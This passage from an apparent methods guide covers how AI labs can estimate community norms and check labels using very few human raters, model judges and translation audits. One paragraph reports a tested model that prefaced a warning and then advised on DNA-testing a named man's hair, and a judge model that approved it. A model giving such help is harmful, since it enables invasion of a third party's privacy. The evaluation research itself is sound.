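Pandita and colleagues also reduced DICES to five raters and reran the analysis, which is the part of their work closest to a small community's situation. The p-values then behaved much like those for Toxicity, and they suspect the small number of raters is the cause in both cases. Toxicity had seemed to need the fewest ratings when the analysis ignored rater identity, so a test with five raters may look more conclusive than it is. Repeatedly sampling from five people reproduces only their views, so the method can estimate how stable a result is for this panel but not what a sixth person would have thought.

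Measuring whether a community is divided takes even more raters. Ratings are *polarized* when they form separate peaks, for example when half the raters call a comment harmless and the other half call it vicious. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) drew samples of different sizes from four datasets on toxicity and hate speech, and found that estimates of polarization improved little beyond 20 raters per comment. Only the two DICES datasets have that many, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

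Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos's measure needs at least three raters in each group, so comparing two districts would take at least six people. Combining many comments doesn't remove this requirement, because two groups may disagree in opposite directions on different comments, and those differences would cancel out. In the two datasets with five or six raters per comment, they found disagreements that no division of the raters could explain. They suspect that the group behind the difference had nobody on the panel. That would not be surprising, since a group that makes up 10% of the population is absent from 59% of random panels of five.

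### The same answers to a question about custom

Whether custom forbids writing the name is a question about a rule, so a rater can be wrong about it. The fourth rater's "yes" no longer represents a quarter of the community, because it may be a mistake. The laboratory can work out how likely that is.

Anthropologists had the same problem when they interviewed a few people about an unfamiliar culture. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed a method for it, now called *cultural consensus theory*. The method assumes that each question has one correct answer for everybody in the group. It also assumes that people answer independently, so they agree only because they know the same things or happen to guess alike. Finally, it assumes that a given person is as likely to know the answer to one question as to another.

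That share is the person's *competence*, $D$. People who don't know an answer guess, and on a yes-or-no question they guess correctly half the time, so the chance of a correct answer is $D+(1-D)/2$. Someone with a competence of 0.7 is right 85% of the time.

Suppose all four raters are that good. If the custom really is "no", then three of them are right and one is wrong, and the chance of these particular answers is $0.85^3\times0.15=0.0921$. If the custom is "yes", three are wrong and one is right, which has a chance of $0.15^3\times0.85=0.0029$. If the laboratory thought both equally likely beforehand, the probability that the custom is "no" becomes

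$$\frac{0.0921}{0.0921+0.0029}=0.97$$

The staff had earlier put the chance that the model's default was wrong at 60%. Starting from there, the result is 98%.

Four raters like these would settle most rule questions. At least three of the four would give the right answer on 89% of questions and the wrong answer on about 1%. They would split evenly on the other 10%, leaving those questions unsettled. Romney and colleagues calculated that nine people with the same competence are enough to settle at least 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence.

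The 97% figure depends heavily on how accurate the raters are. If each is right only 70% of the time, the same three-to-one split gives 84%, and at 60% it gives 69%.

The laboratory's confidence depends just as much on whether the raters' answers are independent. Suppose all four raters learned the custom from the same radio announcer, and the one who disagreed misremembered. Their answers then amount to a single report of "no", and if the announcer is right 85% of the time, the laboratory can be only 85% confident. If instead the three who said no are cousins repeating what their grandmother taught them, and the fourth learned elsewhere, there is one source against another and the probability falls to 50%. It is therefore worth asking each rater who taught them the custom.

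### Estimating who knows

The calculation started with raters who are right 85% of the time, but a laboratory that doesn't know the custom can't mark their answers. Romney and colleagues showed how to estimate competence from how often people agree. Two raters give the same answer to a yes-or-no question if both know it, or if guessing happens to bring them together. If their competences are $D_1$ and $D_2$, the expected share of matching answers is

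$$M_{12}=D_1D_2+\frac{1-D_1D_2}{2}$$

so $D_1D_2=2M_{12}-1$. Two raters who match on 74.5% of questions have a product of 0.49, which is what two people with a competence of 0.7 would produce. One pair can't show which of the two knows more. A third rater adds two more pairs, which makes three equations for three unknowns, and then

$$D_1=\sqrt{\frac{(D_1D_2)(D_1D_3)}{D_2D_3}}$$

Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. Estimates of the students' competence based only on agreement correlated at 0.93 with estimates based on their actual scores. Weighting the answers by competence recovered the correct answer to every question except one about who played Spartacus, which most students got wrong in the same way.

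The researchers then used just four students, two strong and two weak, and recovered 37 of the 40 answers. All three errors came from the ten questions on which the four split evenly. This is encouraging for a panel of four, but the researchers chose these students for their scores, and a laboratory can't arrange for half its panel to be well informed.

### Testing for one shared answer

The method only makes sense if there is a common answer to find. If there is, each pair's corrected rate of agreement should be the product of the two raters' competences, so one pattern should dominate the agreement among all the raters. Factor analysis finds the main patterns, or factors, in a table of correlations and measures how much of the agreement each explains. All raters should have positive competence on the first factor, and by a common rule of thumb the first factor should be more than three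 times as large as the second. For the 41 students, it was about five times as large.

The method can also detect the absence of a shared belief. Weller had asked residents of a Guatemalan city to classify 27 diseases as contagious or not, and as needing hot or cold medicine. Writers on Latin America had often treated both as shared cultural beliefs. For contagion, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%, and the method could classify every disease with near certainty. For hot and cold, the two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values on the first. Romney and colleagues concluded that these residents had no coherent set of beliefs about which diseases needed hot or cold medicine.

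An outsider who asked one resident about hot and cold might well have received a confident answer and taken it for the custom. Asking a few more people would have helped somewhat. The average correlation between two people's answers was 0.69 for contagion and 0.13 for hot and cold. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of four people's answers would have a reliability of 0.90 for contagion but only 0.37 for hot and cold.

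Four raters are barely enough to run this test on their own custom. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that cultural consensus models don't work for a single question, so the laboratory can't test the answer about the dead person's name alone and needs a set of questions on the same subject. Even then, four raters give only six pairwise agreement figures. Estimating the four raters' competences uses up four of these, which leaves two to check whether the theory fits. Three raters give only three figures, and estimating their competences uses all of them.

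Each of those figures is also uncertain. After 12 questions, the estimated product of 0.49 for a typical pair has a standard error of about 0.25, so it could easily come out near zero or near one. After 40 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.14. Asking more questions does help here, because it measures more precisely how well the raters' knowledge matches. Forty yes-or-no questions would take each rater about an hour.

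Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, note that when all the raters give the same answers, the method can't estimate how their competence varies. Passing the test also doesn't show that the raters are independent. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes panels of four invented characters, all played by one language model, that chose sides in 310 dilemmas. The panels for all 20 countries passed, and the first factor was typically about 23 times as large as the second. Four sets of answers from one source will pass the test more easily than answers from four people who learned a custom in different villages.

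### Telling the two kinds of question apart

The three-to-one answer gives the laboratory either 97% confidence or an interval from 19% to 99%, depending on what the laboratory wanted to know. The answer barely helps to decide between these readings. Suppose one custom forbids the name everywhere and each rater is right 85% of the time. The chance that three say no and one says yes is then 37%. Now suppose instead that a quarter of the community lives in districts that allow the name, and that each rater reports the local custom with the same 85% accuracy. The chance that a random rater says no is then $0.75\times0.85+0.25\times0.15=0.675$, and the chance of the same split is 40%. A laboratory that thought both situations equally likely before hearing the four answers would put them at 48% and 52% afterward.

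With so few raters, more of the evidence has to come from how they talk about the question. One sign that a question is about a rule is that a member can get the answer wrong and will usually accept correction from another member. If the fourth rater hears the others mention funeral notices and replies, "Of course, you can't do it there," the question was about a rule. If the rater replies that nobody under 30 minds any more, that is a claim about opinion, and four people are too few to show how many members agree.

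The staff can also ask raters separately what the custom is where they live and whether it would bother them if a machine ignored it. All four raters might agree that custom forbids the name, while two of them don't care whether a chatbot observes it. The laboratory would then know the rule fairly well but very little about how many people want the model to follow it.

Treating an opinion question as a rule question does particular harm to minorities. Cultural consensus theory gives more weight to people whose answers resemble everyone else's, which makes sense if the others know the truth. If they merely hold the more common view, the method scores dissenters as ignorant and gives their answers less weight. Romney and colleagues wrote that data on preferences need other kinds of models. Pothugunta and Lalor nevertheless applied the theory to the World Values Survey, which asks people in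 many countries about religion, migration, happiness and other topics. They caution that a high competence score there reflects closeness to the majority pattern and shouldn't be interpreted as better cultural knowledge.

Mixed cases, in which most people know a rule but several groups observe different versions of it, are probably common. The six or so cases about names in the discussion sessions can help show whether the fourth rater made a mistake or has a different rule in mind. Someone who is right 85% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would get all six wrong about once in 88,000 tries. A rater who differs from the others on one case has therefore probably slipped, while one who differs on all six has a different rule in mind. That rule could be the custom of a whole district or one person's mistaken belief, and asking the same person more questions won't settle which.

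If a second person from that district has the same 85% accuracy as the first, learned the custom separately and also says that people there may write the name, the laboratory can be 97% confident that the district allows it.

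## Using related communities and models to fill gaps

If a second rater from that district never turns up, the laboratory can try to borrow information from similar communities or from a language model that has learned something about this community from text. Borrowing is much cheaper than finding raters, but it always requires an assumption about how closely the source resembles the community. With only four raters, that assumption can easily matter more than their answers.

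### Averaging with the neighbors

Suppose a survey of the surrounding region found that 40% of people would object to a machine writing the name of someone who recently died. In the community, three of the four raters (75%) object. *Partial pooling* estimates the community's share as a weighted average of the two figures, with more weight on whichever is likely to be closer to the truth.

The local figure could be wrong because it comes from so few people. Its variance is $s^2/n$, where $s^2$ is the variance of one person's answer and $n$ is the number of raters. The regional figure could be wrong because communities differ. Let $t$ be the spread between communities, meaning the standard deviation of their true shares around the regional average. Using the regional figure for any one community then has an error variance of $t^2$, if the survey was large. Weighting each figure by one over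 its variance gives the local figure a weight of

$$w=\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2/n}$$

and leaves $1-w$ for the region.

For a yes-or-no question, $s^2$ is at most 0.25, so with four raters $s^2/n$ is at most 0.0625. At that maximum, a $t$ of 0.1 gives a local weight of $0.01/0.0725$, or 0.14, and an estimate of 45%. A $t$ of 0.3 gives a local weight of $0.09/0.1525$, or 0.59, and an estimate of 61%.

Both estimates use the same answers from the raters and the survey, but the first has a minority objecting and the second a clear majority. The estimate crosses 50% when $t$ is about 0.16. The four raters can't show whether $t$ is above or below that value, because $t$ describes how communities differ from one another and all four raters come from the same one. A 95% interval around the 45% estimate runs from about 27% to 63%. That is much narrower than the 19% to 99% from the raters alone, but the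 extra precision comes from the survey and from assuming that $t$ is 0.1.

The laboratory could try to estimate $t$ from the neighbors. Suppose the survey reached 50 people in each of six nearby communities, and 20%, 30%, 35%, 45%, 50% and 60% of them objected. These shares have a variance of 0.021. With samples of 50, about 0.005 of that would be due to chance, which leaves 0.016 for real differences, so $t$ is about 0.13 and the pooled estimate is 47%. But with only six communities, the data are roughly consistent with any $t$ from 0.06 to 0.35. Across that range the estimate moves from 42% to 63%, so even after 300 interviews the laboratory wouldn't know which side the majority is on.

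Partial pooling also works worst for the communities that most need local judgement, those whose customs really do differ from their neighbors'. It reduces the average error across many communities partly by pulling the outliers towards the rest. If $t$ is 0.1, it would take 12 raters, nine of them objecting, to lift the estimate just above half.

Rule questions are easier, because a community either has a custom or doesn't. The share of related communities with the custom can be the starting probability. If 40% of them forbid the name, and three of four raters say this community does too, the probability rises to 96%, assuming each rater is right 85% of the time. If only 10% of related communities forbid it, the same answers give 78%. If the raters learned the custom independently, their answers count for more than what related communities do.

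### Which communities are related

Communities can resemble each other in language, religion, government or livelihood, and the best comparison depends on the question. People who share the community's burial rites are probably the best guide to whether and how to name the dead. For a reclaimed insult, the laboratory might look to young people who use the same slang and websites. A shared government matters for questions that depend on law. A shared livelihood matters for practical dangers, since herders on both sides of a border may use the same animal medicines even if they speak different languages. For Deaf people in a small country, Deaf people abroad may be a closer match than hearing neighbors.

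Choosing related communities by language family would give the wrong answer about the baby in the pram, although it would be convenient because linguists have already worked out the relationships. English and Icelandic are both Germanic, but most English-speaking parents don't leave babies outside to nap. Parents in Finland commonly do, even though Finnish is unrelated to Icelandic.

People who speak the same language can live under different laws and customs. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes tests that several national AI safety institutes ran together. Canada's institute translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to invite misuse no longer did, including one about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose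 Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

The same tests show that models draw on larger related languages even when nobody asks them to. Machine translation into Cantonese kept drifting into Mandarin and needed heavy editing, and the tested models mixed both Cantonese and Malay with similar languages. If a model can slip into the grammar of a related language, it may well also adopt the manners of that language's speakers, and that mistake is harder to see.

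If the four raters agree on ten rule questions, the laboratory's staff can look up how each candidate related community would answer them and prefer the closest match. Questions about mourning should count most, since two peoples may have the same greetings but bury their dead differently. The staff should choose the related communities before looking at their views on the disputed question, because otherwise it is too easy to pick the ones that give a convenient answer.

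### Adjusting for who lives there

Some differences between communities reflect only who lives in them. If older people object to the name more often, a community with many older people will object more, even if its customs are the same as everyone else's. *Multilevel regression with poststratification* accounts for this. Researchers first fit a statistical model to a large survey, predicting answers from characteristics such as age, schooling and district, with partial pooling for groups that have few respondents. They then weight the prediction for each type of person by the census count of such people in the community.

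Suppose the model predicts that 60% of people over 40 and 30% of younger adults object. If 8,000 of the community's 24,000 adults are over 40, the estimate for all adults is 40%. If half of the adults were over 40, it would be 45%.

The method needs a survey that included the relevant question, a census that reports the community separately, and the same characteristics recorded in both. A community with four available raters will often lack at least one of these. The method also can't correct for anything the survey left out. If this community's elders mourn differently from other elders in the region, only people from the community can reveal it.

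### When a model can replace a rater

A laboratory can have a language model judge answers against a standard or simulate a member of the community. Simulation demands more of the model because the model must also supply the standard.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a reasonably strict way to check whether a model is good enough to act as a judge. Suppose the four raters and a model judge each mark 50 funeral notices as acceptable or not. The test sets one rater aside and checks, for each notice, whether that rater or the judge agrees more with the other three. It then repeats this for the other raters.

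Suppose three raters and a judge reject a notice, and a fourth rater accepts it. When the test sets aside the fourth rater, the judge matches all three remaining raters and the fourth rater matches none. When it sets aside one of the other three, that rater and the judge each match two of the three remaining raters, so they tie, which counts in favor of both.

For each rater, the test then compares the share of notices on which the judge did at least as well as the rater with the share on which the rater did at least as well as the judge. Because the judge is much cheaper, the test adds an allowance to the judge's share. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they come from an online crowd. The judge passes if its share plus the allowance is significantly higher than the rater's share for at least half the raters.

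The test requires at least three raters and 30 items, though Calderon and colleagues advise 50 to 100. If only one person, such as an elder, has the authority to judge, a variant of the test measures whether the model's answers or those of less expert people are closer to that person's.

At least one of the six models tested passed on nine of ten datasets, but success depended heavily on what the model had to judge. In a dataset on emotional support for queer teenagers, every model judged sensitivity well, but all failed on four of the ten qualities, often ones that needed more emotional intelligence or context. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a model that judges politeness reliably will also judge responses to grief reliably.

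The test also favors the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge which always gives the raters' majority answer gets a perfect score. That is fine if the fourth rater made a mistake, but if they were describing another district's custom, this judge would never reflect that custom. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test for subjective questions where minority views matter.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed the requirement that the same people label every item. The test draws three human labels for each item and measures how well the labels agree, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It then replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures again. It repeats this many times with resampled items and labels, and the model passes if the evidence shows that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. The test needs at least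 three labels per item, and about 100 items are often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below 0.1 even a model that answers at random can pass.

Across 201 combinations of model and dataset, the 18 models tested as judges passed in 35% with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. Results varied greatly by task. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a hate speech dataset.

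On a set of conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed a test that used all the raters together. When Omar and colleagues tested 13 demographic groups separately, only one of the four passed in every group, and the other three failed with Latinx raters.

Three labels on each of 100 items would take the four raters 5 to 10 of their 40 hours, at 30 to 60 labels an hour. They have time for this, but it would leave room for fewer discussions. Passing would also show only that the judge agrees with these four people. If all four misremember a custom and the judge makes the same mistake, the judge will still pass.

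### How judges perform across languages

Most evidence that model judges agree with people comes from English. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five models judge the same material in up to 25 languages, including translated questions with correct answers, and checked whether the verdicts stayed the same. Average consistency was about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, and it was particularly low for low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor extra multilingual training reliably improved consistency.

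That average makes some of the judges look less consistent than they were. On one set of reading questions, GPT-3.5 correctly accepted 97.7% of the answers, so its verdicts in any two languages must have matched about 95% of the time on average. Its kappa was still only 0.14, because when nearly every verdict is "correct", chance alone would produce almost as much agreement. On harder tasks, the judges did make many mistakes. The models are from 2024 or earlier. The study also measured consistency between languages rather than agreement with local people, and *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out that a judge can be consistent and systematically wrong.

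*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) compared a model judge with human raters in a test of two open models in ten languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise. The judge and the raters disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four languages, including Kiswahili.

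A language's resources clearly don't explain that order. The raters may be part of the reason. Most languages had few of them, each country supplied its own, and they didn't always apply the same standard. The tests also differed. Prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes used them, but the Cantonese test didn't include any such prompts.

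The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one example, the user had a lock of hair belonging to a named man and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human rater thought it enabled an invasion of the man's privacy. Vij and colleagues conclude that a judge can provide a useful baseline but still needs human oversight. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes using two judges instead of one in the institutes' next exercise.

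Researchers often skip such comparisons where they would be most useful. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or established answers in at least one language. Some chose an easy language. For example, one team built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. None of the 33 papers covers an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, so a laboratory working in one has little published evidence to rely on.

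### Extending fifty labels in Singapore

RabakBench, a safety test for Singapore, is probably the clearest example of getting more use out of a few people's labels. For *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) collected Singlish comments from local forums and used models to write more examples that existing filters would get wrong. Six people fluent in Singlish labeled 50 examples for harms such as hatred, insults and self-harm.

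Chua and colleagues compared six models with these people using scores from the alternative annotator test, and kept the best three. These three then labeled all 1,341 examples by majority vote. Another model translated the examples into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, with 20 expert-checked translations per language as a guide. Each translation kept the original example's label, which brought the total to 5,364 labeled examples.

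The three models agreed fairly well with the human consensus, with a kappa of 0.68 to 0.72. These scores may be slightly too high if, as it appears, the same 50 examples were used both to choose the models and to measure their agreement. Reusing labels for translated text is riskier. People in Singapore may threaten to "jump down MRT track" (metro track) when they are just fed up, and most filters flagged the phrase as self-harm. A faithful Tamil translation might sound like a real threat, and the original label would then be wrong for the translation.

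The test also shows how quickly models are improving in less common languages. An older commercial filter, Perspective, scored 1% on the Tamil examples, and the newer Qwen3Guard scored 83%. The score, F1, combines the share of harmful texts a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. But 77% of the examples are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would score 87%. Newer filters clearly catch far more harmful Tamil, but the scores are weak evidence of whether they wrongly flag harmless Tamil.

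The Singapore project had six fluent experts, plenty of forum posts, and models that already understood most of the words. For a language with 40,000 speakers, the laboratory might have none of these. It could still follow the same order, with people labeling first and models labeling more only after their labels match the people's.

### Simulated respondents

Some researchers go further and have a model answer surveys as if it were a particular kind of person. This can work for populations that appear often in text. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a study of 57 surveys about personal care products, in which simulated shoppers ranked the products about 90% as reliably as real shoppers did when asked twice.

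Opinions that vary between populations are harder to simulate. The same paper cites a test on the European Social Survey, which asks people in many European countries about their views. Without a country label, the simulated national averages had a typical correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the label raised this to 0.52, which still accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between countries, even though these countries have their own newspapers, governments and decades of survey results.

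Simulation also makes people within an identity group look too similar and distorts how groups differ (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025). *Beyond the Mean* (2026) lists this excess similarity among several known failures. In another, the simulated answers reversed the direction of a relationship, such as whether older people are more or less likely to hold a view, in roughly a third of cases.

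The flattening likely happens partly because models tend to produce probable answers, and the most probable answer for a group is often its stereotype. Outsiders also write much of the text about small groups. A model asked to speak as an elder from the four-rater community may answer the way a traveler imagines an elder would, and give the same answer when asked to speak as the elder's granddaughter.

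A correct total can hide these mistakes. *Population Fidelity* (2026) shows that simulated answers can match a survey's overall distribution exactly while misrepresenting the groups within it. In the earlier example, 60% of older adults and 30% of younger ones objected, which made 40% overall. A simulation in which 30% of older and 45% of younger adults objected would also give 40%, but it would wrongly show younger adults as more likely to object.

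*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers have to validate each simulation for its particular use. *Beyond the Mean* examines whether a model can recover a whole population's views from a small pilot survey, which comes closest to what a laboratory with four raters would want. But checking the result requires real answers from the rest of the population. Large surveys can provide these for European countries, but nobody has them for a community with only four raters.

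### Asking a model what it doesn't know

Models have learned least about the communities where the laboratory most needs help. If a model has learned little about this community's mourning customs, it will probably substitute customs from a larger neighbor or from English-language text. That is why it puts the dead person's name in the first line. A judge model trained on similar text will tend to approve the line, and a model simulating a community member will probably accept it too. The laboratory would then have three results in favor of its default, all caused by the same gap in the training text.

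Adding more models helps less than it seems to, since they learned from much of the same material. Partial pooling can't correct the estimate either. If the staff replace the regional survey with a model's guess and assume a small $t$, the guess will outweigh their own raters, even though the model's default is what they were trying to check.

The staff need human answers to check how accurate the model is about the community's customs. They could ask it about customs that the raters described in their private interviews, before giving it any of that material. If it gets most of them wrong, they shouldn't rely on it for the others. Even if it gets most of them right, it may still be wrong about the next custom, especially if people seldom write about it.

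### Where models can help

The circularity largely disappears when the standard comes from people. Once the raters have written a rule that the model should leave out the name of someone who died recently, a judge model can apply it without knowing the custom. It has to read an answer, find the names and work out who has died. That mostly takes language ability, which is improving quickly. In tests by Omar and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one of the prompts.

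Adding examples to the judge's prompt can also help. When Calderon and colleagues added four labeled examples, nearly all the judges improved. On one set of summaries, where every model had failed without examples, two passed with them. The laboratory can use some of the cases and reasons its raters will already have produced.

Models can also help with languages in which they judge text poorly. Lemofouet and colleagues describe research in which translating possibly offensive text into English before classifying it worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. This approach suits harms that people everywhere recognize, but it would reintroduce English-language standards when applied to local norms.

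Even a flawed judge can be useful if people correct it. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many model labels with a few human ones. The judge labels all $N$ answers, and people label $n$ of them chosen at random. If $f_i$ is the judge's label for an answer and $y_i$ the human label, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

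where the second sum covers only the answers that people labeled. The first term is the judge's average, and the second corrects it by the judge's average error.

Suppose a judge model accepts 80% of 2,000 answers. Raters label a random 100 of these and accept 60, while the judge accepts 78. The judge's acceptance rate is 18 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62%. If the judge and the raters disagreed on 22 of the 100, the standard error is 4.4 points, compared with 4.9 for the human labels alone. Adding the judge's labels improves precision as much as adding about 23 human labels. With a better judge, which accepted 64 of the 100 and disagreed with the raters on only six, the standard error would fall to 2.6 points. The estimate would then be as precise as one from about 340 human labels alone.

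This would meaningfully reduce the work for four people with ten hours each. The result estimates what those four would have said about all 2,000 answers, but it does not make them more representative of their community.

The same method fails when the laboratory uses it to estimate how many members hold a view. Suppose a model simulates everyone in the community and predicts that 40% object to the name, but only one of the four raters. Three of the four actually object. The correction adds that 50-point difference to the prediction and gives 90%, with a standard error of 29 points. Using only the four answers gives 75%, with a standard error of 25 points. The laboratory would do better to have the judge check thousands of answers against the raters' rule, and to accept the uncertainty about how many members object.

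## Checking labels that few people can read

A judge model that applies the raters' rule to thousands of answers also repeats any mistake in the labels it started from. In the running example, nobody on the laboratory's staff can read the text behind those labels. Suppose the translator of the instructions chose a word for "acceptable" that speakers take to mean "well written". The raters then accept every fluent funeral notice, including those that name the dead. The staff see nothing wrong, because every row in the file has a valid label and the retrained model does well on questions that the same people marked.

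Some researchers use models to do this checking in languages where they lack human readers. For *BabelArena* (2026), a test of AI agents in 23 languages, human experts scored sampled translations in the seven languages with the most resources, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored the other 16. The average was 4.28 out of 5 for the first seven and 3.91 for the eight languages with the fewest resources. The model gave the scores for those eight, so they don't show how human readers would have rated the translations.

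*Translate-R1* (2026) reports 98.4% fidelity in its less-resourced languages after an audit by Claude Opus. The criteria in the audit prompt were that each item be in the right language, have an answer in the right format and be related to the English original. A translation could meet all three and still get a detail of the meaning wrong.

### A hundred lines from each language

The worst errors are easy to find when someone checks. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) audited five large collections of web text that developers used to train language and translation models. The audit used 51 volunteers with knowledge of about 70 languages between them. For each of 205 language samples, one volunteer read up to 100 random lines and marked each line as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language or not language at all. In 87 samples, fewer than half the lines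 were usable, and 15 of those samples had no correct lines. Much of the text labeled Hawaiian in one collection was Twi, a language of Ghana.

Averages hid the problem. In the collection with the false Hawaiian, 72% of lines were correct if every language counted equally, but 93% if languages were weighted by their amount of text. More than 63% of that collection came from eight large languages with nearly perfect text. Developers had also tested their collections mostly on widely spoken languages. A small language's text could therefore be all rubbish without changing any figure people looked at. This is a good reason to report each language separately.

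### Errors in a trusted test

Kreutzer and colleagues compared some of their results with scores on FLORES, a translation test. They had reason to trust it because professional translators had produced it from about 2,000 public English sentences, and evaluators had reviewed a 20% sample of the translations into each early language and required a quality score of 90 out of 100. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), which rechecked four languages with one native speaker each, notes that the creators of FLORES never explained this score in detail.

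In *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024), volunteers who spoke the languages compared each sentence with the English and corrected it where necessary. The table gives the share of sentences they changed in the two public parts of the test.

| Language | First part (997 sentences) | Second part (1,012 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
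| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Xitsonga | Not reported | 8.2% |
| isiZulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |

In one Hausa sentence, the name of the American organization Planned Parenthood had been translated literally, using the words for "parents" and "planned". Several wrong word choices matched Google Translate's, so the reviewers suspected that a translator had used translation software. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic tests, warns that text written by a language model can be as poor as machine translation and needs the same checking by native speakers.

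The difference between the two Hausa parts may be due as much to the reviewers as to the translations. In the sentences they changed, the reviewers made about 19 edits per 100 words in the first part and 40 in the second. They may have corrected small things in the first part, such as a plain "b" where Hausa spelling requires "ɓ", and only serious errors in the second. Abdulmumin and colleagues don't report how often two reviewers agreed, so it is hard to tell. Their appendix seems to swap the Northern Sotho and Xitsonga translations of "I know them", a mistake that few readers of the paper could have noticed.

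### An audit that hid the suspect items

*IndicDBBench* (2026) used a better design to audit database questions translated into Indian languages. Researchers took all 408 translations that an automatic quality score had flagged across five languages, then added 200 unflagged translations from each language and 200 questions in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They shuffled the items so the readers didn't know which had been flagged. Two native speakers independently decided whether each question meant the same as the original, and a third settled disagreements.

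The estimated share of wrong translations ranged from 5.0% in Hindi to 12.7% in Marathi. In every language but Marathi, the automatic score had passed between 76% and 89% of the errors, so a laboratory that sent its readers only the flagged items would have missed most of the errors in those languages.

The audit also shows that the third reader can greatly affect the result. The first two disagreed on about 12 of the 229 Hindi questions, and the final count of wrong translations in that set was only 19.

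Checking a translation doesn't help if the original was wrong. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a manual audit of MILU, an Indian test, that found faults in the questions and led to a corrected version.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Marivate notes that early annotation teams reported agreement inconsistently. When researchers do report it, they often use *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares how much raters disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

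$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement, $D_o$, is the share of pairs of labels on the same item that differ. The expected disagreement, $D_e$, is the share that would differ if we drew pairs at random from all the labels. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. It works with any number of raters, even if some skip items, so it suits a panel whose members may drop out.

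Suppose two raters mark the same 20 answers. Both accept 17, both reject one, and they differ on two, so $D_o$ is 2/20, or 0.10. Of their 40 labels, 36 are acceptances and four are rejections. The chance that two labels drawn at random differ is

$$D_e=\frac{2\times36\times4}{40\times39}=0.185$$

Alpha is therefore $1-0.10/0.185$, or 0.46. If the raters had both accepted nine, both rejected nine and differed on two, they would still have agreed 90% of the time, but alpha would be 0.81. High agreement means less when most labels are the same, as with GPT-3.5's verdicts on the reading questions. The first two readers of the Hindi questions agreed on 94.8% of them, but Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters, was only 0.67.

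Alpha is also unstable with so few labels. If one rater in the first example changes a single label, so that both raters reject two answers and differ on one, alpha rises from 0.46 to 0.78. Alpha is useless for a single question. Three noes and one yes about the dead person's name give an alpha of exactly zero, because the labels on that question are also the only ones available for calculating chance agreement. A laboratory should publish the counts along with alpha.

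### When alpha misleads

The raters who understood "acceptable" as "well written" could easily have an alpha of 1. They would accept the same fluent notices, reject the same clumsy ones and never consider the names. Alpha measures how interchangeable raters are, and two people with the same misunderstanding are fully interchangeable.

Low agreement can be just as misleading. Suppose two of the four raters come from a district that forbids the name and two from one that allows it. They judge 12 answers. On the six that don't involve names, all four agree, accepting three and rejecting three. On the other six, the two pairs give opposite judgments. Alpha is 0.35 for the whole panel, which looks like careless work, but 1 within each district. If the staff dropped the two raters who most often disagreed with their favorite rater, they would remove one district's custom from the data.

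Calculating alpha separately for each district would reveal the pattern here, but that requires at least two raters per district, which a community with four raters may not have. Kreutzer and colleagues had a simpler version of the problem when their volunteers didn't know how to mark a sentence that was nearly correct but in the wrong dialect. They recommend a separate category for such sentences.

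### Three annotators for Hausa

Regional differences matter for hate speech too. The Hausa word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, according to *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), a collection of labelled tweets in 15 African languages. Two careful people could therefore label the same tweet differently.

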